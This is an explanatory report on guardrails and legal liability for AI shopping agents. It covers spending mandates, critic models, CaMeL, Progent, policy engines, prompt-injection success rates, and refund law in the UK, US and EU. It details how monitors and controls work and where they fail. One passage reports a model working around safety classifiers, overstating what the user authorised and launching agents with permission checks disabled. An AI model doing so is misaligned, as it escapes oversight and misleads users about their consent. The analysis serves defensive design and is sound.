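The limits work very differently on the £60 blender in case A and the £35 wrong cartridge in case B:

| Control | £60 blender | £35 wrong ink |
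|---|---|---|
| £40 limit per payment, on the card or in a signed mandate | Stopped | Allowed |
| Token requested for the exact price of the order | Allowed | Allowed |
| £100 total budget | Allowed if £60 remains | Allowed if £35 remains |
| List of trusted sellers | Allowed at a trusted shop | Allowed at a trusted shop |
| Signed list of exact items | Stopped unless the blender is on the list | Stopped only if the list has the right cartridge and not the wrong one |

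The £40 card limit blocks the blender purchase, but it can't give Ana the chance to decide that she asked for. The deployer's software has to detect the declined payment, ask her whether to go ahead, and obtain new authority for that one order if she agrees. Otherwise, she may miss a blender she wanted, or the agent may look for another way to pay.

A signed list of items is more promising for the ink purchase than any limit on amounts or sellers, but its value depends on when the agent makes the mistake. If the agent lists the correct cartridge and later puts the wrong one in the basket, the shop's software must refuse the order. If the agent misreads the compatibility list first, it will list the wrong cartridge for Ana to sign. She may sign without noticing, and the shop will then confirm that the order matches what she authorised.

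The deployer's software can check that the ink fits Ana's printer before the agent submits the order, because it already has the printer model she named and can obtain the seller's compatibility list. In theory, the mandate could include this condition instead, but every shop would then need reliable compatibility data and software that could test the condition.

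## Guardrails that act while the model is running

An inference-layer guardrail is a check in the software around a running model that can allow, block, change or escalate an input or a proposed action before it takes effect, whether or not the model's own output supports that decision. An example is software that compares a cartridge with Ana's printer before the deployer sends the order.

### What sets it apart from other controls

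Training and instructions in the prompt make the right behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested how well such instructions work. They gave 16 models simulated decisions about clothing and hotels, and asked 15 people, each playing the customer, which purchases an agent could make without checking first. They turned each person's answers into a short list of conditions, such as asking first if the item is non-returnable, and added the list to the agent's instructions. This made every model less likely to buy without authorisation. In cases where the person had not authorised a purchase, GPT-5-mini bought 74% of the time without the list and 20% with it. Even with the list, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, bought in 11% of these cases, and the worst in 48%.

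A guardrail at the inference layer can use Ana's request to judge an order and stop it before she pays. Card limits can't take her request into account, and a later review happens after she has paid.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against prompt injection by where they intervene. Some train the model to resist injection, some filter or restructure what the model reads at inference, and some restrict its actions from outside. The last two kinds belong to the inference layer. The paper adds that filters generally rely on learned behaviour and so offer no hard guarantee.

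The phrase "inference-layer guardrail" comes from engineering, and regulators do not appear to use it. The FCA comes closest in its November expectations, where it asks firms to understand the "controls necessary to manage those risks in real time" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine), but those controls need not be at the inference layer.

### One purchase, step by step

For Ana's mandate, the checks might run like this:

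```
WHEN the agent opens a page
    IF the screen detects instructions aimed at the agent
        withhold the page and log it
    ELSE
        store the text as data, labelled with its source

WHEN the agent proposes an order
    match = second_model(Ana's request, order, product evidence)
            returns "fits", "unclear" or "conflicts"

    IF seller is on the banned list
       OR category is outside the mandate
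       OR spent_this_month + price > £100
       OR match = "conflicts"
            decision = BLOCK
    ELSE IF price > £40
       OR seller is new to Ana
       OR match = "unclear"
            decision = ASK ANA
    ELSE
            decision = ALLOW

    log the request, evidence, order, match, rules and decision
```

**Screening.** A classifier checks pages for instructions aimed at the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three such detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. The detectors often missed attacks and often flagged harmless text. The later steps therefore need to work even when a page contains an attack.

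**Separation.** The software keeps what the shop wrote apart from what Ana wrote. The light version puts markers around page text so that the model treats it as untrusted, but this may fail. The strict version never shows page text to the model that decides what happens next.

A second model compares the proposed order with Ana's request. How much it can check depends on how much she specified. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts the requests in a shopping test into three kinds. A request for two more of last month's T-shirt is fully specified, so the model can look up the shirt and compare it with the order. A request for a smart watch leaves the details open, so the model can reject a toaster but has little basis to reject a mediocre watch. A request to do whatever Alice asked for in her email leaves even the action open, so almost any order could be right.

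**Fixed rules** are checks, written in ordinary code, on the price, seller, category and running total. The software should reserve the money for one order before it tests the next. Otherwise, if Ana has spent £40 this month and the agent proposes two £35 orders at the same moment, each would pass on its own, even though together they would bring her total to £110 and put her over her monthly limit.

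The software follows the strictest result, so a "fits" from the second model can't override the £40 rule. If the second model crashes or returns an invalid answer, the software should treat the result as "unclear" and ask. A deployer can run the fixed rules first to avoid paying for a model call on orders that would fail anyway.

**Logging.** *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that payment protocols sign the transaction but not the decision that led to it, and that the agent may hold the only record of the terms shown at the time. A log of only the order and price would lose those terms, so the log should also include a copy of the product page.

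The sequence protects Ana only if every order passes through it in a form that the software can read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under the pointer. A guardrail that receives only the coordinates of a click has no price to compare with £40. A structured checkout call, such as Shopify's, at least identifies the moment of purchase, so the software can read the basket before letting the call through.

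### Fixed rules and model-based checks

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and anyone who can read the rule can predict it. But a fixed rule can't interpret meaning, so a £40 limit allows a £35 purchase of the wrong ink, and a rule about household goods depends on the shop's category labels being accurate. A model can infer that "for soft water only" makes a product unsuitable for Ana's dishwasher, but it may miss the phrase or accept a false claim next to it.

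DataRobot's *How much guardrail does your AI agent need?* recommends using models for checks that need interpretation, and fixed rules outside the model for transaction limits, approved recipients and required approvals. DataRobot sells AI software to businesses, but the experiment by Shimizu and colleagues supports dividing the checks this way.

Shoppers in the test scenarios set a price ceiling. When an otherwise ideal item cost 20% more than the ceiling, the 16 models bought it in only 0.4% of cases. A price rule in code would have prevented those purchases, but there were few to prevent. The models did much worse when the evidence was weak because reviews disagreed about the feature the shopper cared about or the page did not mention it. Under the most permissive instructions, they bought the clothing anyway in about 40% of such cases, and no rule about price or seller would have blocked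 those purchases.

A model-based check caught every weak-evidence purchase by all 16 models. Before each purchase, a separate, cheaper model read the product information and judged whether it settled the shopper's concern. If it didn't, the software asked the shopper a question instead of making the purchase. Relying on the agent's own assessment of the evidence would have caught only 60% of the weak-evidence purchases, which supports using a separate model. Under the most permissive instructions, the check produced 181 questions, compared with 657 if the agent had asked about every purchase. It asked needlessly about 2% of the purchases with complete evidence.

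The check would be harder to carry out in real shops. The researchers created the weak evidence by editing the information that the check looks for, and they applied the check to recorded decisions, not live purchases. On a real product page, the answer may appear only in the 300th review. Telling the models to buy only when certain also prevented the weak-evidence purchases, but it made the models hold back much more than the people wanted.

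People also disagreed about when an agent should ask before buying. Even when the item suited the shopper, the evidence was complete, the price was normal and returns were possible, 37 of 63 judgements were against buying automatically. A deployer that sets one threshold for everyone will overstep with some customers and pester others. A simple statistical model did better once it had learned from 30 to 40 of a person's own decisions. For the median participant, it then correctly predicted 79% of the time whether they would allow an automatic purchase.

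### Google's checks in Chrome

Chrome's browsing agent combines both kinds of check. Parker (2025) explains in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that the planning model is inherently exposed to prompt injection because it reads web pages. Google therefore added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which vetoes any proposed action that does not serve the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, not raw page content, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. After a veto, the planner tries another approach, and after repeated failures it can hand the task back to the user. Google Cloud lists the critic among the protections in Chrome's auto browse feature.

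Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. A separate gating function, which does not see web content either, decides which sites are relevant to the task. The full design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The first release used only the second list. A classifier checks every page for injected instructions while the planner works. Chrome uses a fixed list to identify banking and medical sites and asks for the user's permission before the agent visits one. The agent also tries to pause before a purchase and either get the user's permission or ask the user to complete the last step.

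Parker gives no catch rate, false-alarm rate or delay for any of these guardrails. Google runs automated attacks against the agent and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches, but neither fact shows how often a wrong order gets through.

Because the critic is isolated, it can miss mistakes. In case B, it would probably approve the agent's action because Ana wants ink and the agent is adding ink to the basket. The evidence that the cartridge doesn't fit is on the page that the critic must not read.

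### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind research, takes the separation further. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent into a privileged model that plans and a quarantined model that reads. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted text but cannot call tools.

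For Ana's ink, the planner might write:

```
offers = search("ink for X200 printer")
choice = reader("cheapest offer that lists the X200", offers)
buy(choice)
```

The planner writes all three lines before any model has read a product page. Text on a page can affect which cartridge ends up in `choice`, but it can't add a fourth line that buys a gift card. The interpreter also labels each value with its source and who may read it. A policy can then block, for example, sending Ana's address to anyone except the shop delivering the ink.

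Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. Each model faced 949 attack attempts per set-up. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
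| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The few attacks that succeeded against ordinary CaMeL did so because agents lost track of which text was untrusted when they handed work to each other. The extended version keeps trusted and untrusted text separate during these handovers. CaMeL helped the older models most. No attacks in this test succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark and does not show general immunity.

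CaMeL makes agents less capable. On 112 professional tasks in another benchmark, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. The extension lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. CaMeL reduces capability partly because the planner must write code to handle search results before seeing any, so the developer has to document the format of each tool's results in advance.

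Shopping on ordinary websites is harder still, because the plan has to allow for cookie banners, login pages and unseen layouts. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that use a screen. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. With this adaptation, the strongest models kept at most 57% of their normal performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

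The separation also leaves a gap that matters for case D. A page can't add commands, but it can still supply false information, and the plan will use it. If a seller's page falsely presents £38 as a bargain for a water filter, the reader may pass that on as fact.

### Rules for tool calls

Progent checks each tool call against a written policy without changing the agent. A policy might allow searches anywhere but checkout only at two shops and up to £40. Its software blocks any call that no rule allows.

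Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every errand, so a model drafts it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then determines whether each change narrows or widens the agent's permissions. Changes that narrow them take effect automatically, while those that widen them need approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

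With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Shi and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. To imitate a careless user, the researchers had the software approve every change that loosened a policy. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools that closely resembled legitimate ones.

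*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies, and that automatic updates still depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver addresses part of this objection, because a deceived model can't widen the permissions unnoticed. But the solver only compares the old permissions with the new. If the model misreads the compatibility list and narrows the policy to the wrong cartridge, Progent will apply the change without asking anyone, because the new policy is still narrower than the old one.

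AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules of this kind. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a check and a response. Their example concerns a money transfer. If the recipient isn't a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. Ana's £40 rule would look much the same:

```
rule @ask_above_40
trigger Checkout
check price_above_40
enforce user_inspection
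end
```

A rule can also stop the agent, run another action or have the model re-examine its plan. In tests, such rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that run code, and added only milliseconds of delay. The tests covered code, robots and self-driving vehicles but not shopping. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robots, about 96% of what they flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. A deployer that lets a model write its purchase rules should therefore check for missing rules as well as reviewing the ones the model wrote.

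### A commercial policy engine

Businesses can buy this kind of check as a service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) released one in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It works at a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS says that once a customer attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks everything by default, and rules then permit particular calls under particular conditions. One AWS sample rule lets an authorised agent process refunds below $200, and a similar rule could let Ana's agent complete purchases of up to £40.

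AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that lets developers write rules in plain English. The service converts them into Cedar, a formal policy language, and uses automated reasoning to find rules that are too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy. A newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions about what has already happened in a session, so a rule can require approval before a transfer or keep a running total under a budget. A rule can also use a score from a model-based check, for instance to block a purchase when a detector's score indicates that a prompt injection is likely.

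These conditions cover one session, so they could not enforce Ana's £100 monthly limit on their own. The deployer would have to store the monthly total elsewhere and supply it with each order. Amazon says the delay is measured in milliseconds.

An engine like this enforces whatever rules the deployer writes, so its catch rate depends on those rules. It controls only the calls that go through the gateway. If the agent has a browser with Ana's card saved and the browser's traffic bypasses the gateway, the £40 rule will not run.

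### Resistance to prompt injection in 2026

Published success rates for prompt injection attacks on browser agents have fallen sharply. In August 2025, Anthropic began a trial of a Chrome browser agent. Jeffrey's *Claude for Chrome arrives despite 11% prompt injection success rate* reports that new safeguards had cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, and that the agent needed the user's approval to buy anything. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gave a browser attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios.

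If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval) despite the result of zero out of 129. The result applies to the model in Anthropic's own software, so a deployer that uses the model in different software would have to test it again.

A more general test by the security firm Gray Swan gave attackers 15 attempts. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.8% against Fable 5, compared with 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark.

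Determined attackers have defeated many published defences. A low attack success rate is therefore a reason to trust an agent with small purchases within a firm spending limit, but not to remove the limit.

The same system card reports that, during Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5.1 in rare cases worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a few cases it also launched other agents with permission checks disabled. All of this behaviour together appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. A shopping guardrail should therefore read Ana's limits from the deployer's records, never from the agent's account of them. If a check stops working, it should block orders until someone repairs it.

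### False alarms

Suppose that 100 of a deployer's 10,000 purchases are wrong, and that a check catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong purchases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct purchases | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The check raises 288 flags, and only 90 of them (31%) are right. It catches 90% of wrong purchases and mistakenly flags only 2% of correct ones, but there are 99 correct purchases for every wrong one, so that 2% amounts to 198 false alarms.

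Asking the customer about a flagged order is better than blocking it, because blocking every flagged order would stop 198 good purchases to prevent 90 bad ones. A flagged order has a 31% chance of being wrong, compared with 1% for an order picked at random. By the rough test used earlier for approvals, if Ana has an 80% chance of noticing a mistake, asking her about a flagged £6 pack of bin bags is worth £1.50, compared with 20p for her time. If customers notice 80% of the 90 flagged mistakes, they will stop 72, and 28 of the original 100 will still get through.

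The result depends heavily on how common mistakes are. If only ten of the 10,000 purchases were wrong, the same check would raise about 209 flags, nine of them correct. Customers who saw 22 false alarms for every real one would soon approve purchases without reading the warnings.

To make the flags more reliable, the deployer should concentrate on reducing false alarms. Catching all 100 wrong purchases instead of 90 would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 31% to 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would raise it to 65%.

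A second check with the same accuracy catches more wrong purchases only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two checks together would miss one wrong purchase instead of ten, but false alarms would almost double, to 392. In practice, the mistakes are often related. For example, two models that misread the same compatibility table will both approve the same wrong cartridge.

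### Ana's cases

The sequence treats four of Ana's purchases as follows, assuming again that only the seller of the water filter is new to her:

| Case | Page screen | Comparison with her request | Fixed rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: £60 blender | Finds nothing | Conflicts if she never asked for one | Above £40 | Ask or block |
| B: £35 wrong ink | Finds nothing | Conflicts, but only if the check has the compatibility list | Pass | Block with the list; without it, perhaps allow |
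| D: £38 water filter | May detect an injection; passes a sales claim | Fits | New seller | Ask |
| E: £6 bin bags | Finds nothing | Unclear, because she has bought two sizes | Pass | Ask |

Case A needs only the price rule. In case E, the second model is useful because it can match "the usual" to two different past orders. The software should run this check when she sends the request as well as at checkout, so that it can ask her which one she means before the agent compares shops.

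In case D, the agent asks Ana only because she hasn't used the seller before. It would buy the same £38 filter from a familiar shop without asking. A price comparison would cover both situations. For instance, the software could ask her whenever an order costs at least £3 more and at least 10% more than the same product elsewhere. The filter costs £6 more, a difference of nearly 19%. The software must fetch the other prices itself, because an agent that judges a price to be a bargain may not have looked for them.

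The outcome in Case B depends on what the second model receives. If it gets only "printer ink, £35", the order appears to fit the request. If it gets the whole product page, it can find the compatibility list, but the seller's text can also mislead it. A deployer can use CaMeL's solution. A quarantined model copies the printer numbers from the seller's list, and ordinary code checks whether Ana's printer is among them. The code passes the order if it finds the number, blocks it if the list is complete and the number is missing, and refers the order to Ana if there is no list.

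That turns a question of meaning into a fixed rule, although the rule still relies on one AI model to copy the numbers correctly. Also checking the printer manufacturer's list would catch some copying errors and some seller errors, but it would cause a few false alarms, such as when a seller writes "fits all X200 series printers" and Ana owns an X205.

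## Who bears the loss when an agent buys wrongly

Some wrong purchases will get past every guardrail, and somebody has to pay for them. Suppose Ana's agent buys the £35 ink that doesn't fit. Her contract with the shop determines whether she owes the price, and payments law determines whether her bank has to refund it. Her contract with the deployer, together with consumer law, determines whether the deployer has to compensate her. She can lose against the shop and the bank and still have a good claim against the deployer.

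### Software is not a party to the contract

An AI agent cannot own money or owe a debt, so the law attributes its acts to a person or a business. In the United States the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The official comments treat such an agent as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. The drafters were mostly thinking of programs that reorder stock within preset limits. They thought software might one day act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if it did.

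Section 10 lets people escape some mistaken orders, but it fits Ana's case poorly. Suppose a person using a shop's automated checkout types 100 instead of 10, and the checkout gives her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She can escape the order if she promptly reports the mistake, follows reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and has not benefited from them. In case B, the error was made by Ana's own software, and the comments leave such system errors mainly to the contract and the general law of mistake. A confirmation screen also removes the right to escape, and an agent may click through that screen without Ana seeing it.

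UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide's factors for identifying that person include who deploys the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. The deployer runs Ana's agent, but she set its limits and receives the goods, so a court would probably treat the order as hers. She may not finally bear the loss, though, because the Model Law doesn't affect any claim she has against the company that supplies the agent.

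Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, a seller cannot rely on an agent's action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. Ana cannot use this rule for the wrong ink, because the shop doesn't know which printer she owns. In case D, a seller who hid instructions to her agent in a product page would know that she didn't expect the agent to obey them, so the seller could not hold her to the purchase. Case A is harder for Ana because the AP2 payment protocol normally hides her price limit from the shop, so the shop can say that it didn't know about the limit.

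Existing contract law can lead to similar results. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software made at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the trading program, found no knowledge of the mistake, and upheld the trades. An ordinary shop knows even less about Ana's printer. But the programs in that case were deterministic, and the court's approach is harder to apply to a model whose choices its developer cannot predict.

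Contracts can also fill the gap. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* describes a joint project with UNCITRAL to draft terms that businesses can use in deals with each other until legislation is passed.

### Refunds from a UK bank

Under regulation 76 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment service provider must refund an unauthorised payment as soon as practicable, and no later than the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. It may take longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports its suspicion. Regulation 74 requires the customer to tell the provider about an unauthorised or incorrectly executed payment without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after the debit.

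Regulation 77 of the Payment Services Regulations 2017 lets the provider charge the customer up to £35 when someone misuses a lost or stolen card. A customer who was grossly negligent can lose the whole amount. But neither rule applies to most online purchases, where the customer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. Whether Ana bears the loss therefore depends almost entirely on whether the payment was unauthorised.

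A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form she agreed with her payment provider. Her consent does not depend on which product is bought. If Ana's standing consent covers payments up to £40 and her agent buys the wrong ink for £35, the bank has made a payment she agreed to and owes her nothing.

The £60 blender in case A is harder. If Ana set the £40 limit with her bank, the payment falls outside her consent and the bank should refund it. If only the deployer's app held the limit, the bank can argue that it received a valid token, the agreed form of consent. Ana can reply that, under regulation 75, the recorded use of a card does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. Solicitors Journal finds no specific guidance on liability when an AI agent helps to start a payment.

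Regulation 79 might help Ana. It covers payments made through a seller, as card payments usually are, when the customer's authorisation did not state an exact amount. The customer can claim a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their past spending and the circumstances. Hotel and car hire charges are the familiar examples, but a standing mandate also leaves the exact amount open. Ana could argue that she did not expect a £60 charge after setting a £40 limit. She could not make that argument about the ink, because the £35 charge was within her limit.

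Credit card purchases have further protection under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. If the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the goods, the customer has the same claim against the card company as against the seller. The item's cash price must be more than £100 and no more than £30,000, so none of Ana's five purchases qualifies. Even a higher price would not help her much in a case like B. If the agent spent £350 on an accurately described printer that was too big for her desk, section 75 would not apply because the seller did nothing wrong.

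These rules were still in force in late 2026. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asked whether the provisions on consent and liability need updating for payments made by agents. Mondaq's *To Modernity And Beyond!* (2026) says the new regime is apparently meant to start by the end of 2028, but that the date may slip.

### Debit and credit cards in the United States

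If Ana had an American debit card, Regulation E would apply. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit (BankersOnline, *Part 1005*). The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access to her account, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, officially interprets the exclusion as applying even when a relative or colleague goes beyond what the consumer allowed, which leaves her to bear the whole loss (*Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*).

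Ana probably can't get a refund from her bank, even though software is neither a relative nor a colleague. If a court regards the agent as her tool, she made the payment herself. If it regards the deployer as the person to whom she gave access, the exclusion applies. Either way, she can't recover the cost of the blender from her bank. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes this point as largely settled. A UK bank might have to refund the same purchase.

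Under the American rule, it also matters whom she tells when she withdraws her permission. If she cancels it in the deployer's app on Monday and the agent places an order on Tuesday, she may still be liable because she didn't notify her bank.

When a transfer is unauthorised, Regulation E limits the consumer's loss to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and normally to $500 if she doesn't. She can lose more if she doesn't report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the bank sending the statement. A transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the card details through fraud. That covers a fake shopping app that tricks Ana into entering her card details, but probably not case D, in which the seller misled her agent without taking control of the card.

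Regulation Z covers credit cards and caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. A payment counts as authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority depends on the impression the cardholder gave to others and, according to Mondaq, arguably extends to an agent that exceeds its instructions. So the blender purchase would probably count as authorised under Regulation Z too.

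Regulation Z also lets Ana dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to dispute it in writing. Counterfeit toothbrush heads clearly qualify. Correctly described ink shouldn't, but according to Mondaq, some customers are likely to present an agent's poor choice as a delivery problem. If such a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss even though it did not make the mistake.

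### The old and new EU rules

EU countries still apply the second Payment Services Directive, PSD2. The British regulations began as the UK's version of it, as Which?'s *Payment Services Regulations 2017 (PSD2)* explains, so the two share the same basic rules on consent, refunds by the end of the next business day, and a 13-month limit for reporting. After a theft, the customer bears up to €50 of the loss, and countries may reduce that amount. Unlike the UK regulations, the directive has no general exemption for online purchases, so a grossly negligent customer may have to bear the full loss. As in the UK, the main question in Ana's five cases is whether her consent covered the payment.

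A new Payment Services Regulation will apply directly in every EU member state. EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026) still described the EU as introducing the wider package in November 2026. The negotiators agreed that payment providers should refund customers when criminals impersonate the provider, and should cover losses if they fail to use suitable fraud prevention. Online platforms that ignore reports of fraudulent content would have to compensate the providers that refund the victims. These provisions deal with fraud, so they don't cover Ana's purchase of the wrong cartridge from an honest shop.

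### What the deployer owes

Ana is the buyer in the sale itself, so Munday's view that deployers keep legal responsibility for their agents is most useful here. In the UK, a business that supplies a service to a consumer under a contract must use reasonable care and skill, and it cannot exclude that duty in its terms. Ignoring a compatibility list does not look like reasonable care, but Ana would still have to show that a reasonably careful service would have avoided the mistake, and there is no agreed standard for shopping agents yet.

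EU law requires a digital service to match its contract and consumers' reasonable expectations, even if consumers provide personal data instead of paying. Ana can seek a correction or a price reduction for the service under this law, but national law governs compensation for the £35. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money wasted on ink.

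American payments law does not settle disputes between a user and a deployer. According to Mondaq, courts will probably apply common-law principles case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. For example, an agent might book a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious, if unstated, condition. Ana has a stronger case than the passenger because she named her printer.

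### The two-stage test

Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* notes that a user who gives an agent £100 a month has not specifically authorised any purchase. The law firm suggests that regulators may split authorisation into two stages, asking first whether the user authorised the agent to act for her, and within what limits, and then whether the purchase fell within those limits. The deployer might have to take some responsibility for the second stage.

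If a criminal's software uses Ana's card, the payment fails the first stage of the test and the bank refunds it, as it would today. The blender passes the first stage but fails the second. The toothbrush heads, the water filter and the bin bags pass both, so the test does not help Ana with them.

If only amounts, dates and categories count as limits, the ink passes the test and Ana pays, but if "for my X200 printer" is also a limit, she didn't authorize the purchase. It makes sense to hold the deployer to those words, because it received them, but not the bank, which didn't. The second stage of the test would therefore work better with two possible outcomes. The bank would refund payments that break a limit it could check, and the deployer would compensate Ana when the agent breaks a limit that only the deployer could check.

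### The comparison with payment fraud

UK law already requires refunds for some payments that customers authorised. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending them money. The sending provider must usually reimburse the victim, up to £85,000, and the receiving provider pays half. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that regulators might treat fraud through AI agents the same way. Pinsent Masons thinks the scheme will probably need to be extended to cover agents that criminals manipulate, for instance through prompt injection.

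The comparison works reasonably well for a large fraud by bank transfer. It is weaker for household shopping, partly because the scheme does not cover card payments. Providers may also deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim, unless the customer is vulnerable, and all five of Ana's purchases cost less than that. Case D is also difficult to fit into the comparison because the scheme protects customers whom criminals deceive, and Ana never saw the seller's page. Only her agent acted on it.

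The comparison fails altogether for the wrong ink, because the scheme excludes ordinary disputes with genuine suppliers. Extending it to them would undermine the reason for sharing the cost. A provider that holds a fraudster's account should have to pay half, because that gives it a reason to check its customers. The provider that serves an honest ink shop has nothing to correct, but it would still pay half, while the deployer whose agent misread the list would pay nothing.

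### The five cases compared

In every case in the table, Ana pays under the same mandate with a debit card issued in the place shown. The table excludes any money she recovers by returning the goods.

| Case | UK | United States | EU | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: £60 blender | Bank, if the £40 limit was part of her consent to it; otherwise Ana, with a good claim against the deployer | Ana, with a good claim against the deployer | As in the UK | Open in the UK and EU; in the US, largely settled for the bank but not the deployer |
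| B: £35 wrong ink | Ana, with a possible claim against the deployer | Same | Same | Fairly settled for the bank and shop; open for the deployer |
| C: £22 counterfeit toothbrush heads | Seller; in practice Ana, if she can't recover the money | Same | Same | Settled in principle |
| D: £38 water filter | Ana, after an ordinary sales claim; seller, after a false statement or prompt injection | Same | Same | Fairly settled for false statements; open for prompt injection |
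| E: £6 bin bags | Ana | Ana | Ana | Fairly settled, because her request was unclear |

The jurisdictions differ mainly in case A. A British or European bank may have to respect a limit that the customer set with it, whereas under Regulation E the customer bears the risk that someone she gave access to will exceed their authority.

### Why the wrong ink often costs the user

In case B, the shop sent the cartridge it had described, and the bank paid the right amount to the right shop. The mistake arose between Ana's request and the agent's order, so neither the shop nor the bank has broken a duty to her. Sheppard Mullin expects disputes of this kind, in which the customer calls a charge unauthorised while the bank and merchant regard it as a valid purchase by the customer's agent.

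That leaves the deployer. Ana would have to prove what she asked for, using logs that the deployer holds, and then argue about reasonable care. Few people would do that for £35. She may also have accepted terms like those of the Link wallet, which make her responsible for such mistakes.

The principle behind making the user pay is that a party using an automated system in its trade-related activities bears the risk of what the system produces. The guide to the UNCITRAL Model Law starts from this principle. It is reasonable for a company that can test its software, set the software's limits and allow for errors in its prices. Ana can do little of this, though she can write clear instructions, as she did in case B.

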